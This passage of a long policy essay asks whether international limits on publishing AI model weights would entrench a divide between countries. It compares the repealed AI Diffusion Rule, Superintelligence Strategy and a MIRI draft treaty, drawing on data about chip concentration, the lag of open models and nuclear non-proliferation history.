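The rule was much milder on weights. A summary on LexBlog describes a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the rule exempted any model whose weights were already public. The Bureau's reason, which Gomes quotes, was that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights "currently outweigh the risks". He thinks the exemption made the control on weights largely symbolic, since Llama, DeepSeek and every other open-weight model qualified for it automatically.

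Oddly, the exemption let a company publish its weights to the whole world without a licence, while a company that kept its weights private needed one to move them to a data centre abroad. But it was the most important part of the rule for the haves-and-have-nots objection, because countries without leading developers kept their access to published models. Indian and Canadian universities could download the same Llama model, though the Indian ones would have had more trouble buying the chips to run it.

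The rule never took effect in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Commerce Department promised a replacement and meanwhile issued guidance that using Ascend AI chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. The US had given up the tiers but still expected to decide which chips other countries could use.

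The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule removed the entry for AI model weights from the American export-control list, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Weights that a developer has published remain outside the controls. The government can still demand a licence for a particular model. It did so for Anthropic's in June 2026, in an order that covered foreigners even inside the US, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

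The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also creates new divisions between countries over chips. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. A country could in principle get off the list by stopping the smuggling, so these divisions are less rigid than the NPT's. But American companies in those countries are exempt if they meet certain reporting conditions. A Brazilian cloud company and an American competitor, both operating in São Paulo, would therefore face different rules because of where they are headquartered.

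The November rule also restricts what data centres may do with the chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, converted from the technical unit of chip performance that Morrison Foerster give. The US has dropped its special rule on weights but still controls much of the hardware that makes weights useful. If Beijing goes ahead with its own plans, which Uren described as possible export restrictions, countries that rely on DeepSeek or Kimi will again be subject to a decision they had no part in.

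### Superintelligence Strategy: keeping AI from terrorists

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI at the time. Their paper also draws on nuclear history, but more on deterrence and efforts to keep weapons from terrorists than on the NPT's two classes of state.

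Hendrycks and his two co-authors expect the great powers to go on developing AI, restrained by the threat of sabotage, which the three call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals could spy on the project, attack its computers or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. The three also want states to prevent "rogue actors", above all terrorists, from obtaining AI that could help them make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, developers would protect their weights from thieves, and models would have safeguards against dangerous requests. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the US to compete hard, for example by making more of its own chips.

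A rule against giving such models to terrorists hardly discriminates between states. Norway and Nigeria both benefit from it, and neither has to accept a lower rank. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is a precedent. It obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups, whether or not it has such weapons itself.

A uranium supplier can sell to a power station that accepts inspections and refuse a buyer it doesn't trust, but a developer who posts model weights online can't choose who downloads them. To keep a dangerous model from a few terrorists, the developer has to withhold the download from every hospital, university and start-up as well. The loss is greatest in countries that have no leading developer of their own. A rule aimed at terrorists can therefore discriminate between states in effect, unless trustworthy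 users everywhere can get the model another way, such as through hosted access or a private transfer of the weights to a vetted laboratory.

The definition of "rogue" also matters. If it is based on conduct, such as supporting terrorist groups, governments can argue about the evidence and a country can change its behaviour. If Washington just keeps a list of unfriendly governments, it creates country tiers again. Deterrence by sabotage also favours some countries over others. No rule stops Brazil from starting a large AI project, but Brazil couldn't credibly threaten an American or Chinese one, and its own would be easier to attack. The states that can do the most damage would have the most influence over everyone's AI, even though no treaty gives them that right.

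### The MIRI draft: a ban on everyone

A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to stop the leaders as well. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), sets out a complete draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every kind of mental task, and they believe that building it with present methods would probably lead to human extinction.

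The draft limits training runs by size, measured in FLOP:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the run in advance, open the code and data to inspection, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- For a model that already existed when the agreement began, further training is illegal above 10²³.

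A technical body could grant exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

A second set of limits applies to chips, because inspectors can find hardware more easily than software. Within 120 days, every member would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unmonitored laboratory with 16 H100s would reach the lower training limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

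The main difference from the NPT is that these limits apply to OpenAI and DeepSeek as much as to a start-up in Lagos. The draft prevents anyone from training new models above the limit, but it is not strictly a limit on weights, since no article forbids publishing the weights of a lawfully trained model.

Some legal inequality remains. The US and China would initially be the only countries on the council that controls the agreement, and only their inspectors could approve a medium-sized training run. The draft also divides members of the agreement from non-members, to whom members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them. The treaty text that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same division by letting only members own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised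 them. A non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member country, though Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could end that access too.

A government can cross this division, unlike the one in the NPT. Any country that accepted the MIRI draft's limits could have access to monitored chips. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to take part, and they present legal access to chips as a reason to join.

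States would, however, be much less free to stay out than they are under the NPT. If a non-member were building superintelligence, the draft would authorise members to stop it, first by means such as sanctions and, as a last resort, by cyberattack or military force. Leaving would also be hard, because a state would have to give twelve months' notice, four times as long as under the NPT, and hand over or disable every large group of AI chips on its territory before it left.

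So defenders of this agreement can't answer the objection by saying that treaties bind only their signatories. Scher and colleagues would reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no country can claim a right to build it on its own territory. That reply is strong for someone who accepts their view of the danger, but a government that doesn't will see two powers enforcing their own rule on everyone else.

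### Could a newcomer repeat DeepSeek's run?

The draft's rules on training are the same for everyone, but countries and companies would start from different positions. DeepSeek used about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train R1 and published its weights in January 2025. OpenAI used about 5×10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B and published its weights that August. Both runs exceeded the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the agreement, a laboratory in Indonesia could not lawfully train its own model the way DeepSeek did, however many chips it had or inspectors it invited. If it cheated by training on 16 H100s, the largest group it could keep unmonitored, it would need about eight years to repeat DeepSeek's R1 training run and about ten to repeat the one for gpt-oss.

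DeepSeek couldn't repeat its run either, but it doesn't need to because it already has R1. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the draft lets the owners keep all of them. Members have no right to see a model someone else trained unless the owner allows it. OpenAI, for example, would keep its unpublished models and could keep selling hosted access to them.

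The Indonesian laboratory could still use R1 and gpt-oss, because Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. It could also adapt them with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, a fortieth of what R1 took, though it would need the inspectors' approval above 10²² FLOP. Its main disadvantage would be the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones on the day the agreement began. Every open-weight release before that day would narrow the gap.

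The MIRI draft lets developers keep whatever they have trained before it enters into force, so during negotiations every company with enough chips would have a reason to train the largest model it could. The NPT avoided this problem by using a cutoff date that had already passed.

Some of the treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents required more of the leading powers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the US and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to delete a model. It concentrates on training because controlling how people run existing models would take much more invasive checks, which its drafters thought in August 2025 were not yet obviously needed. They say that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running,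 an agreement would have to control its use as well. That would make the agreement more equal, because it would also limit what the leaders could do with the models they already have.

### What better algorithms change

A training limit in FLOP doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model as good as R1, which took 4×10²⁴ FLOP, would need about 1.3×10²⁴ after one year and 4.4×10²³ after two.

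The Indonesian laboratory could then match R1 within the limit about 15 months after R1's release, and match gpt-oss about 18 months after its release. It still couldn't repeat DeepSeek's run, but it could get the same result with a smaller one. R1 was released in January 2025, so its level would have come within the limit around April 2026, before any such agreement existed. After about five and a half years, the laboratory wouldn't need the inspectors' permission.

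At the same rate of progress, matching a leader's closed model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a hundred times the limit, would take a little over four years. The owner could improve the old model only slightly in the meantime, because of the limit on further training. These estimates are rough because progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress by itself.

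If algorithms kept improving, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would become fairer over time. Newcomers and leaders could use the same new methods with the same amount of compute, and the leaders' head start from older, larger runs would shrink. But the limit would also become less safe, because that much compute would eventually be enough to train the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues choose safety in their draft, which tries to keep the ban effective by forbidding research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, allowing only approved methods in training runs above 10²² FLOP, and letting the technical body lower the thresholds. If those measures worked, the Indonesian laboratory would be stuck with the methods known when the agreement began, and the older closed models could stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted.

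### Which designs discriminate

NPT+ would divide states into two classes, as the NPT does, and the Diffusion Rule did the same for access to chips. Both discriminate in law, because a state's rights depend on belonging to a favoured group. The MIRI draft discriminates mostly in effect, because it sets the same training limits for all members but those with large models would start ahead. The important exception is the powers it gives the US and China. Denying dangerous models to terrorists would hardly discriminate between states, provided that trustworthy users in every country can get access on the same terms.

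Equal rules don't necessarily leave outsiders better off. A generous NPT+ club might give a hospital in Kenya hosted models that steadily improve, while the MIRI draft would keep general-purpose AI from improving much for anyone. A government might prefer the club if it cares most about getting better AI, though it would prefer the MIRI draft if it cares most about its rank among countries.

| Design | Who may train new advanced models | What outsiders lose | Discrimination between states |
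|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | The club's members | The technology itself, though perhaps not hosted access | In law |
| AI Diffusion Rule (repealed) | Anyone with enough chips, which the US rationed by country | Chips and some closed weights, but not published weights | In law |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States and companies, under threat of sabotage by rivals | Downloads of the most dangerous models | Hardly any if access is equal, otherwise in effect |
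| MIRI draft | Nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from approved exceptions | For newcomers, the chance to match older models; for non-members, chips too | Mostly in effect, but in law for the US and China's special powers |

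## Whether weight limits would freeze the present order

The haves-and-have-nots objection is partly a prediction that a limit on model weights would preserve a ranking of states and companies that would otherwise change. If the ranking would stay the same without a limit, the limit isn't what preserves it. If governments couldn't enforce the limit for long, it would do little to preserve the ranking.

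### Who has the chips

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first attempt to map where in the world people can rent computing power for AI. They used the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies to list every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres in one area, and noted which regions offered the graphics chips (GPUs) that AI developers use. As of October 2023, 39 countries had a cloud region and 30 had one with GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

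China had slightly more GPU regions than the US (27 to 22), but its chips were older. Only nine regions worldwide offered Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training. Eight were in the US and one was in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and his colleagues sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips good enough to develop models, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running them, and a "Compute Desert" with none, which included most countries.

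The same researchers have since done a larger census of nine companies, including three European ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and that 24 of those countries had hardware for training. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Ownership was even more concentrated. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

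The rise from 30 countries to 33 is not good evidence of slow progress. The newer census covers more companies and probably uses a stricter standard, since the older one had found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru as well as Brazil. Both also count places rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred GPUs counts as much as one with tens of thousands.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips are. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, as of October 2026, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Its earlier estimate, for May 2025, gave the US about three-quarters and China 15%, but covered only large clusters of chips, so the two estimates don't show that China's share has fallen.

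A few companies own a growing share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The location of chips doesn't determine who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely, so a researcher in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the US and concluded that building one at home doesn't guarantee a country control if a foreign company runs it.

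So the order that critics fear a weight limit would freeze already exists, and these figures show no sign that it is weakening. If open weights are weakening it, they must be doing so by spreading finished models, because they don't spread the means of making them.

### How far behind are open models?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the best open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and on longer attacks against simulated computer networks. One of these attacks, on a simulated company network, had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

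The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, and got about as far in the simulated network attack as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated open models' lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for those released from January to September 2025. It treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

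Newer and broader measurements give less clear evidence that the followers are catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026, using a different index. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

| Test | When published | How far open models trailed |
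|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The followers seem to be staying a few months behind a fast-moving frontier. AISI also warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

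Public models that trail closed ones by a steady interval are still very valuable to people who can't train a model themselves. Suppose the best public model is six months behind the best closed one when a weight limit begins, and nobody publishes a better one afterwards. Two years later, the public model would be 30 months behind. This is the worst case, since developers could keep publishing better models below the threshold, some weights would leak, and many users would buy hosted access to newer models. Still, under a limit, most countries would stay at the bottom of the ranking, and the gap between the models they hold and those the leaders hold would grow.

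The loss would also be greater now than when critics first made the argument. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but they think GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

### Two ways to lose access without a treaty

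Defenders of weight limits can reply that open weights don't make anyone independent, partly because a downloaded model is useless without chips. Gomes writes that countries without specialised hardware can download smaller versions that run on ordinary servers. These are useful, but they are all that a ministry in the Compute Desert could run in its own building, so the gaps in the table don't apply to it. To run the best open models, the ministry would probably have to rent chips from an American or Chinese company.

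A customer who rents chips is less dependent on the supplier than one who rents a model. If Anthropic ends a customer's access to Claude, no other company can restore it without Anthropic's consent, whereas a customer cut off by a cloud company running GLM-5.2 can take the same model file to another. A market for this hosting exists, and AISI used it to run the open models through companies other than their developers.

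Gomes argues that falling prices won't necessarily end the shortage of hardware. According to Stanford figures he cites, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but he says this is the price of using a model somebody else has trained. Training a leading model still takes a concentration of chips that few countries have, and a country that uses models cheaply through hosted access still sends its data through a foreign provider.

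The other reason is that the supply of good open models depends on a few companies. The leading open models in the AISI and Epoch cyber tests all came from China, and so did both models that Cloutier and colleagues single out. Any of these companies could stop publishing, either because it wanted to charge for its best models or because the Chinese government told it to. The temptation to charge must be considerable, since Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. But giving models away is one way for a company in second place to win users.

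If the Chinese companies stopped publishing models, the ones people had already downloaded would keep working but would fall behind, just as they would under a treaty. So critics can't assume that without a weight limit the world would keep getting free models nearly as good as the best. But if Z.ai stopped publishing today, a company in France or the US could take its place, whereas a binding limit would make that illegal for everyone.

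### Scarce inputs

Whether a limit could hold depends partly on how AI differs from nuclear material. Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear parallel in an AI Frontiers article and name three differences: AI has no scarce input that a few states can withhold, it has far more uses, and its value rises by degrees. They treat the ease of copying as part of the first difference, but it affects the objection separately.

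A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Few countries can produce either, so suppliers who act together can keep both materials from everyone else. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has nothing equivalent. They accept that chips come close, since Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But they expect this dominance to be temporary because China has a strong incentive to catch up. They also point to large-scale smuggling and better algorithms that let developers do more with fewer chips.

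Sastry and colleagues had already made the opposite case in 2024, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Gomes quotes their view that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and has an extremely concentrated supply chain. An AI data centre uses a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips that must be made and shipped, while data and algorithms don't leave this kind of physical evidence.

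The evidence since then mostly supports Sastry and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and finds that one Taiwanese foundry still makes most of the chips in AI data centres. Epoch AI expects Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could be about 1% by 2028. China may well catch up eventually, but not soon enough to make the bottleneck irrelevant to a treaty signed in the next few years.

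Chip smuggling has been substantial. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a likely range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press reports about chips that disappeared from legal supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

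The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI compute but only about 3% of the world's. For an American official trying to hold China back, that means export controls have leaked badly. But the leaks have hardly changed how compute is distributed globally, and a small country without China's money and trading networks could expect to get far less through them.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about algorithms is stronger. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4. It matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks, largely because its developers chose their training data carefully. Although the comparison covers only some benchmarks, it shows that a group with modest hardware can achieve more than its share of the world's chips would suggest.

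The scarcity of chips strengthens the have-nots' objection. If chips were plentiful, a country that could no longer download a good model could train its own. Because chips are scarce, most countries can get a good model only by downloading it, and a weight limit would prevent that. Defenders can fairly say that a treaty limiting weights didn't cause the shortage, but its drafters would know about the shortage when they wrote it.

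### Copying

Plutonium can't be copied, so a state that wants ten bombs needs ten times the material for one, and controls on the material apply to every bomb. A developer uses scarce chips once to train a model, and anyone with the weights can then copy them for almost nothing. Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy lists Sastry and colleagues among those who accept that the analogy is limited in this way. They note that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

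Gomes thinks weights are more like encryption software than centrifuges. In the 1990s the US government tried to stop the export of strong encryption and failed, because people could copy the code freely.

The comparison with encryption is right about published weights but less convincing about unpublished ones. Programmers abroad could write their own encryption from public mathematics, without a billion dollars' worth of chips. Nobody can reproduce a closed model's weights that way. The months-long gap between open and closed models is evidence that companies can keep weights secret for a while, because routine leaks of the best weights would have closed it.

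A weight limit would thus be easiest to enforce at the moment of publication, against companies that have offices, staff and bank accounts, and close to hopeless to enforce against people who already have the file. Almost every capable developer would need to be in a country that enforced the limit, because one release from anywhere else would give that model to everyone. That is conceivable today, since nearly all the strongest developers are in the US or China, but it would become harder to achieve as chips and know-how spread. The limit would therefore last only as long as the scarcity of chips kept the number of developers small.

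Secrets also leak before anyone publishes them. In a study Hatz describes, Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, examines how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord concludes that even with that level of secrecy, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

Copying therefore weakens the charge that a limit would permanently freeze the present order, but leaked weights wouldn't reach all the have-nots equally. A state with a capable intelligence service might steal a model, and a criminal group might buy one. The limit is meant to stop such groups, yet they would be the first to get around it. A public hospital in Ghana, which the limit was never aimed at, would be among the last, because it couldn't build its services on stolen weights, however easy they were to copy.

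### Breadth of use

Nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of weapons. Horowitz and Kahn note that less than 10% of the world's energy comes from nuclear power. A country that gives up the bomb can still have a modern economy, as Germany and Japan do. AI is useful in offices, laboratories, schools, factories and armies, and many of its uses aren't dangerous. Being shut out of AI would probably harm a country far more than giving up nuclear weapons.

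This difference strengthens the charge more than any other, but it also has the thinnest evidence. Horowitz and Kahn describe how widely people can use AI, but they don't discuss what a country would lose by being excluded. The loss would depend on where the treaty set its threshold, the price of hosted access, and whether a rule could restrict a model's dangerous abilities without also restricting its useful ones.

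AISI's tests give a rough idea of the price difference between open and closed models. Using developers' advertised prices, AISI compared the cost of tasks that both an open and a closed model solved every time. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much. These were hacking exercises, and advertised prices reflect business strategy as well as cost. Still, if a limit removed the cheap models, the difference would matter much more to a university in Bangladesh than to one in Boston. Closed providers would also have less reason to keep prices down.

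The same breadth of use would make a limit harder to keep, because almost everyone would have a reason to look for a way around it. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls encourage people to find substitutes, so the controls give the controlling country time rather than lasting exclusivity. A weight limit would probably work the same way. The excluded would lose a great deal while it was in force, and that loss would make it less likely to last.

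### Value by degrees

A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that even an old, crude one changes how other states treat that country. AI models are more like aircraft or engines, because a better one is worth more but last year's still works. A clinic that uses a year-old model to translate for its patients still benefits from it, even if a company in California has a newer one.

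This weakens the charge. If the value of models rises by degrees, a country that can't download the best one isn't as disadvantaged as a country without the bomb. It may have most of what it needs, and a high threshold would leave it free to use and improve every model below that threshold.

Critics of weight limits can argue that a high threshold, which restricts only frontier models, is pointless or that it is cruel, but it is hard to see how it could be both for the same user at the same time. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that open models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business and many military uses, in which case controlling the frontier would achieve little. But if those models are good enough, withholding only the frontier would also deprive most users of little.

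The critics' best reply is that some uses, unlike translation, are competitive. A bank's defences become less effective when attackers have a better model than the bank. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders without that access don't get the same benefit. Under a lasting limit, the gap would also grow beyond a few months. A six-month-old model may be nearly as good as the newest one for most purposes, but a five-year-old model may not be.

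Horowitz and Kahn also make an exception for superintelligence. They call it an ambiguous and unproven concept but accept that it could give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. AI would then resemble nuclear weapons, because a country would either have the decisive system or not. Those who want the strictest limits tend to think this is likely. If they are right, a rule that only stopped publication would leave the most dangerous kind of freeze in place.

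### Whether the comparison is still useful

Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is worth keeping despite the differences between the technologies, though she is replying to critics of the analogy in general rather than to Horowitz and Kahn. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and selected 43. She finds that the analogy is often useful in ways that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Researchers can use it to find precise terms for rivalry and deterrence, learn from plans that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ, she counts that as a useful lesson too.

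Her selection of works favours this conclusion somewhat. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations about AI, so most of the remaining writers had already decided that the comparison was worth their time. Her finding is also compatible with the main claim in AI Frontiers, because someone can learn a great deal from the NPT and still think it a bad model for an AI treaty.

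The most useful case in Hatz's review for the question of a freeze predates the NPT. In 1946 the US presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed dangerous nuclear work over to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. They think the NPT became possible only later, when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

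If they are right, the objection can defeat a weight limit even if the limit would not freeze the present order. Governments decide whether to sign a treaty based on what they expect it to do, and one that looked like an attempt to freeze the order might never get the signatures it would need to have that effect.

### Would restriction push AI out of sight?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a different argument against restriction. In his April 2026 paper, he argues that limiting access without offering a supervised alternative "may displace risks rather than reduce them". He expects people to turn to informal channels, rely more on foreign cloud companies and move to providers outside Western rules. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI and wouldn't necessarily be safer.

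He supports this with several kinds of evidence. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about seven months. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools against the rules. By 2025, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free programs let people run compressed versions of such models on home computers.

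The smuggling case shows that people evade limits on chips when the profits are high. The survey suggests that employees evade bans at work, though some of those organisations only suspected it. Most public AI tools also run on the provider's servers, so when an employee secretly uses one, the employer can't see the questions but the provider can still see every one. The growth of Hugging Face shows how hard it would be to police downloads, but restriction can't have caused that growth, because publishing weights was legal at the time.

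None of this evidence comes from a weight limit. It is reasonable to infer that people would evade one, given how they have behaved under other restrictions. It is a much bigger step to infer that evasion would leave the world with less oversight than it has now, and Gomes doesn't measure whether it would.

That step is open to doubt, because someone who runs an open model on a private computer is already unmonitored, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a limit. If a weight limit led that person to use an illegal copy of the next model, monitoring would be no harder than before. If they bought hosted access instead, a provider would see their requests for the first time. Restriction could also reduce visibility, for example if developers stopped documenting their models and hosting them on well-known sites. The net effect could go either way, depending on how many people chose each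 route.

Gomes's third expectation, that demand would move outside Western rules, applies to a limit that only Western countries adopt. He has that case in mind when he doubts that any single jurisdiction's restrictions could contain open models. If China joined a treaty, the same rule would cover the most obvious alternative suppliers, though it would still be hard to enforce.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* reaches a more modest conclusion than its title might suggest. It accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain if nothing replaces what people lose. It favours leaving weights open and building checks into the chips that run them. But it also considers pairing a restriction with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, and argues that this would keep more use where somebody can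 audit it. Even then, it predicts that some people would avoid the monitored services, mainly those trying to escape oversight, and they include the people a weight limit most needs to stop.

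## What the NPT promised in peaceful technology, and what it delivered

Gomes's idea of pairing a restriction with subsidised access has a precedent in the NPT. Most members gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries able to provide that help have had more than fifty years to do so.

### What Article IV promises

The promise is in Article IV of the treaty text that UNODA publishes. Its first paragraph protects every member's "inalienable right" to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The right applies only "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a country that is building a bomb, or helping another to build one, can't rely on it. The paragraph allows Egypt to build a power station, for example, but doesn't require any country to sell it one.

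The article's other paragraph goes further and commits all members to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Those able to do more must also help develop such uses, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with the needs of developing regions in mind. This duty is real but vague. The drafters set no amount, price or deadline, and they assigned no court or committee to decide whether a supplier had done enough. A supplier can also rely on the word "possible" to refuse a sale it considers dangerous.

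Article V made a more precise promise, but it delivered even less. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release trapped gas. The article promised non-nuclear members the benefits of such explosions at a price that excluded research costs. No non-nuclear member ever received those benefits, because the method was dirty and uneconomic.

### How help reaches a country

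The offer of peaceful nuclear technology is older than the treaty. In his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to a new international agency, which would put it to use in medicine, farming and electricity. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, a hostile account, traces the proposal to a secret panel under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel's grim findings about Soviet nuclear weapons reached Eisenhower early that year. McManus and Marshall's *United States Nuclear Export Controls* dates American nuclear cooperation with other countries from the speech and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

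The new agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA. It never received the large pool of uranium that Eisenhower had described, because the US and the Soviet Union preferred to deal with countries directly. It does offer a technical cooperation programme, most of which has little to do with power stations. Health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security took the largest shares of the money in 2025, according to a statement by the EU (2026) to the IAEA's board. In the 1990s, for example, the IAEA helped wipe out tsetse flies on Zanzibar's main island, where they infected cattle with a deadly disease. Technicians bred male flies, sterilised them with radiation and released them, so that wild females mated without producing young.

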